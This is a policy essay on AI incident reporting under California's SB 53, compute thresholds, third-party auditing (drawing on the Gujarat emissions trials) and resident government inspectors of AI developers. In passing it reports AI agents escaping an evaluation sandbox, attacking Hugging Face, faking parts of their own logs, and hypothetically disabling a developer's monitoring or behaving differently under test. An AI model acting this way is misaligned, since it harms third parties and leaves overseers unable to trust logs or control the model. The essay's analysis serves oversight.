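2. It did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this as excluding OpenAI's test altogether. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the wording of the act: the test was meant to measure hacking, and nobody seems to have designed it to make models escape and attack a real company.
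3. The behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is the hardest to show, because the damage was so far from 50 casualties or $1 billion.

The third condition requires the developer to settle the most disputed question before it reports anything. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need the report to find out how dangerous the event was. Snow also spoke roughly two weeks before METR published, and the public can't tell whether his office knew about the faked logs.

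A wider definition alone would not have given the public much information, because the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Even legislators and the governor may receive California's incident reports with passages removed, and the public can't obtain the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), so Californians would still have learned of the breach from Hugging Face.

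But a wider definition, covering any unauthorized activity by an agent under test, could have given the state an earlier warning. If OpenAI recognised such activity by the end of May, the 15-day deadline would have fallen in mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This assumes that the irregular activity in May looked serious enough to report, and METR and Redwood agreed not to pursue whether it did.

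**OpenAI's proposed change.** On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

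This definition would fit the Hugging Face breach well. It might not cover a model that escapes and posts harmlessly to GitHub, or one that switches off its developer's monitoring but never leaves the company's network. Outsiders are least likely to discover incidents like these. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field or reveals a security failure. Because their definition is vaguer, they would let an agency refine it by regulation. They would also allow a brief first notice, with details later, so that staff can deal with the incident before writing a full report.

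### Filings, frameworks and enforcement

Nobody outside the government knows how many incident reports California has received. Developers submit them through a confidential channel, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the office's first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. That summary may also reveal little, because if the breach of another company by a swarm of agents didn't count as an incident, the total could be zero even in a year with many escapes.

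In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't prove they had had none. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. In their November review of the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues said that California's tasks include improving the flow of information about serious incidents.

The duty to publish a safety framework has had a more visible effect. Anthropic published a framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025, before the law took effect. But frameworks can get weaker. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version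 with a justification, so readers can see what changed but the state can't hold the developer to its old promise.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment that its framework promised for models with that rating. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

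The Midas Project did this without an insider, by comparing two public documents, the framework and the system card. California law now requires both kinds of document. This is the best example so far of the act working as its supporters hoped, because an outsider could check whether a company had broken a commitment. But OpenAI's defence was that the framework was ambiguous, and a company that expects such challenges has good reason to write its next framework more loosely.

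California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. He may be more successful than Congress was in getting records, though the breach itself apparently broke no reporting rule. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California does not require audits that would show whether developers are complying. If a developer skipped a promised test without saying so, its public documents would show this only if the developer contradicted itself in them.

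**Europe.** OpenAI did notify the EU about the breach, though it may not have been legally required to. It may have done so because of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. The code asks for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. If the code was the reason, a voluntary commitment backed by a regulator led to a report that California's statute did not.

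The rest of the EU's results are hard to judge because much of what its AI Office receives stays confidential. The office could have learned a lot or very little in its quiet first four months. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the EU share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so American officials might learn about American models from the EU.

### Strong models below the threshold

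SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that had advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, and said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high.

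The act uses the threshold to determine both which companies are frontier developers and which of their models need a transparency report. A single model above the threshold brings a company under the act, but the company doesn't have to report on models below it. Anthropic could therefore be a frontier developer with a published framework, yet California might not require transparency reports for some of its strongest models. Anthropic publishes system cards for them anyway, as it did before the law, but the act would then let it stop.

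The incident definitions have the same gap. The clauses on stolen weights, loss of control and deception cover only frontier models, so an escape by a strong model below the frontier threshold wouldn't count as an incident even if somebody died.

Better algorithms will widen the gap. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, and reaching a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026.

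| Year | Operations needed | Above California's line (10^26)? | Above the EU's line (10^25)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 1 × 10^26 | At the line | Yes |
| 2028 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2030 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

At this rate, the EU's lower threshold lasts about two years longer than California's. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, the EU's would last only about 15 months longer. A lower threshold works for longer, but legislators would have to keep lowering it, and each cut would extend the law to more old or specialised models that pose little danger.

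When a strong model appears without a transparency report, outsiders also can't tell whether the developer broke the law or the model fell below the compute threshold, because training compute is an internal record. Requiring developers to tell the state each model's training compute confidentially would solve this at little expense. If a developer gave a false figure, an employee could report it, and that would be a good use of an award if the penalty were large enough to fund one.

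A better rule would depend on the company instead of the training run. For example, a legislature could cover the most capable general-purpose models of any developer with more than $500 million in revenue, however it trained them. This would miss a small company that invents a much better method, but so does the current rule, which also misses strong models from one of the largest developers in the world. California's Department of Technology could propose such a change in its first yearly recommendations.

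### Why auditors in Gujarat started telling the truth

An auditor might correct a developer's reports when they are vague or incomplete. The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

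Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial of a different system with the regulator, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned 233 of them at random to the new system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- the plant got an auditor by random assignment and couldn't choose one
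- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee
- independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants, about a fifth, and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings

The researchers also sent staff to check plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that about 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was about 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit.

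The plants' emissions then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, a modest drop that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. More honest reports evidently made owners think the regulator might act.

Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants where the client hadn't chosen them, so the problem was the arrangement rather than a shortage of honest auditors. The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the first three were introduced together, but reports became even more accurate when accuracy affected auditors' pay.

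The changes support each other. Suppose an auditor can keep a client worth $1 million in profit by issuing a false pass. If the regulator rechecks a fifth of all audits, the penalty for a false pass must exceed $5 million to deter the auditor. If the regulator also assigns clients at random, the auditor gains nothing from a false pass, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

AI auditors will have a harder job than the auditors in Gujarat. Two people who measure emissions from the same chimney can expect similar results, but a model's behaviour varies, and there is no agreed limit to judge it against. Checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised is easier, because an auditor should be able to confirm that from the logs, and rechecks would work best for this kind of audit. The regulator in Gujarat could also punish plants that failed, and without that power honest reports might have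 changed nothing.

### The plans for auditing AI developers

Illinois has partly applied this lesson by limiting auditors' financial ties to the developer. But the developer still hires and pays the auditor, who will want the contract again next year. The review of the Hugging Face breach had a related weakness. METR and Redwood could report honestly on what they saw and still miss what OpenAI had excluded from the terms of their review.

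The White House plan is weaker. On December 3, 2026, the administration's AI task force and the companies in its September accord agreed that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and the parties also set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Companies face no penalty for missing the December deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

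Four weeks is a short time to find a good auditor, and a company in a hurry may hire whoever is available and agreeable. When California's legislators still planned to require yearly audits in SB 53, they meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. Even so, the accord could bring in auditors a year before Illinois requires them, and a company that publicly missed the deadline would face pressure to explain why.

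Three bills in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would examine the models.

| Plan | Who examines the developer | Main government power | Status in early December 2026 |
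|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | None if a company misses a deadline | Nonbinding, auditors due by December 31 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Can block a model, but sets no binding safety standards | Revised House bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Must approve an advanced model before release | Senate bill |
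| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Sets safety standards and can block release | House discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. The original aimed to set uniform national rules instead of leaving a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The revised version, like the other two bills, leaves stronger state laws in place. Jay Obernolte, the bill's original Republican sponsor, has not formally joined the revised version. OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

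Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organizations, supports the FRONTIER Act because he expects a competitive market of verifiers to keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can, according to Capitol Releases. In Gujarat's competitive audit market, auditors competed partly by passing their clients. Freedman adds that verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. That would help if failures were frequent enough to expose careless verifiers, but a verifier could approve poor safeguards against a rare catastrophe for years without being caught. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills will work much better if the regulator assigns the verifiers, pays them from a common fund and repeats some of their tests.

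A federal law could also reduce the incident reports California receives. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the federal rule need not require any reports to California.

### Inspection as a rival to reports and rewards

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before the companies' own staff deploy them. Inspectors with a legal right of access can examine the models directly, whereas a disclosure rule relies on the developer to report what it knows, and a reward scheme relies on someone else to find the fact or risk a career to reveal it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff called independent monitors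 inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, although the MONITOR Act, which he sponsors, gives the testing to verification organizations.

Inspectors can find facts that the other methods struggle to reveal. They can read an incident log that no outsider knows about, compare a safety framework with the tests the company actually ran, and run a test that nobody has tried. They also don't depend on the legislature having defined "incident" correctly in advance. An evaluator working at OpenAI in May 2026 could have asked about the irregular activity while it was still unexplained, two months before it was in the news.

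Placing government evaluators at AI developers needn't cost much, because there are so few developers. Ten evaluators at each of six developers would cost $36 million a year, assuming $600,000 per evaluator for pay and support. That is not much more than the $25 million bounty needed, in an earlier example, to make it worthwhile for an outsider to hunt for a single internal log. Recruitment would be harder, because the government would be competing for staff with the companies it inspects.

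Other industries have long used resident inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept them at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and moves them on after at most seven years to keep them from growing too close to the people they watch. The same concern arose in banking after the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs, in 2012. She said she was dismissed for refusing to soften a finding about how Goldman handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason, but recordings she had secretly made suggested that some of her colleagues were reluctant to challenge Goldman.

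More inspection doesn't always help, either. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a second trial in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), in which the regulator inspected a random set of plants much more often than usual. It cited those plants for more than twice as many violations but was no better at finding the extreme polluters, and average pollution did not fall significantly. Officials had already been using their judgment to target the worst plants, and the extra random visits mostly found smaller offences.

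AI inspectors would face the same difficulty at a company that produces far more records than ten people could read. Employees know where to look, and an award or a protected channel for tips could encourage them to direct an inspector to the right log. The inspector could then open it without asking the employee to take any documents out of the company. This would also reduce the award needed for a tip, because the employee would risk less.

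Inspectors would have to be careful with developers' logs, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs. A developer's records could therefore mislead a regulator even if the company was hiding nothing. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would do some of their own testing, which helps, but a model may behave differently when it is being tested. A separate record of what agents do, kept where the agents can't change it, would help inspectors more than a larger staff would.

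Companies can fairly object that evaluators who see unreleased models and their weights become targets for spies, and that an administration could use what evaluators find to help a company it favours or hurt one it dislikes. Limited access would reduce both dangers. For example, evaluators could query a model on the company's own computers without copying it.

Inspection also leaves the public uninformed unless the law requires publication. An evaluator's report may persuade the Commerce Secretary to block a model, or it may be filed without further action. OSHA made nearby employers safer by publishing its inspectors' findings in press releases. Congress could likewise require a short public summary of each AI inspection, with a publication deadline and the dangerous details removed.

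Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act soon, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, but the Commerce Secretary would have to rely on evidence volunteered by developers, their auditors and their employees to decide when to use it.
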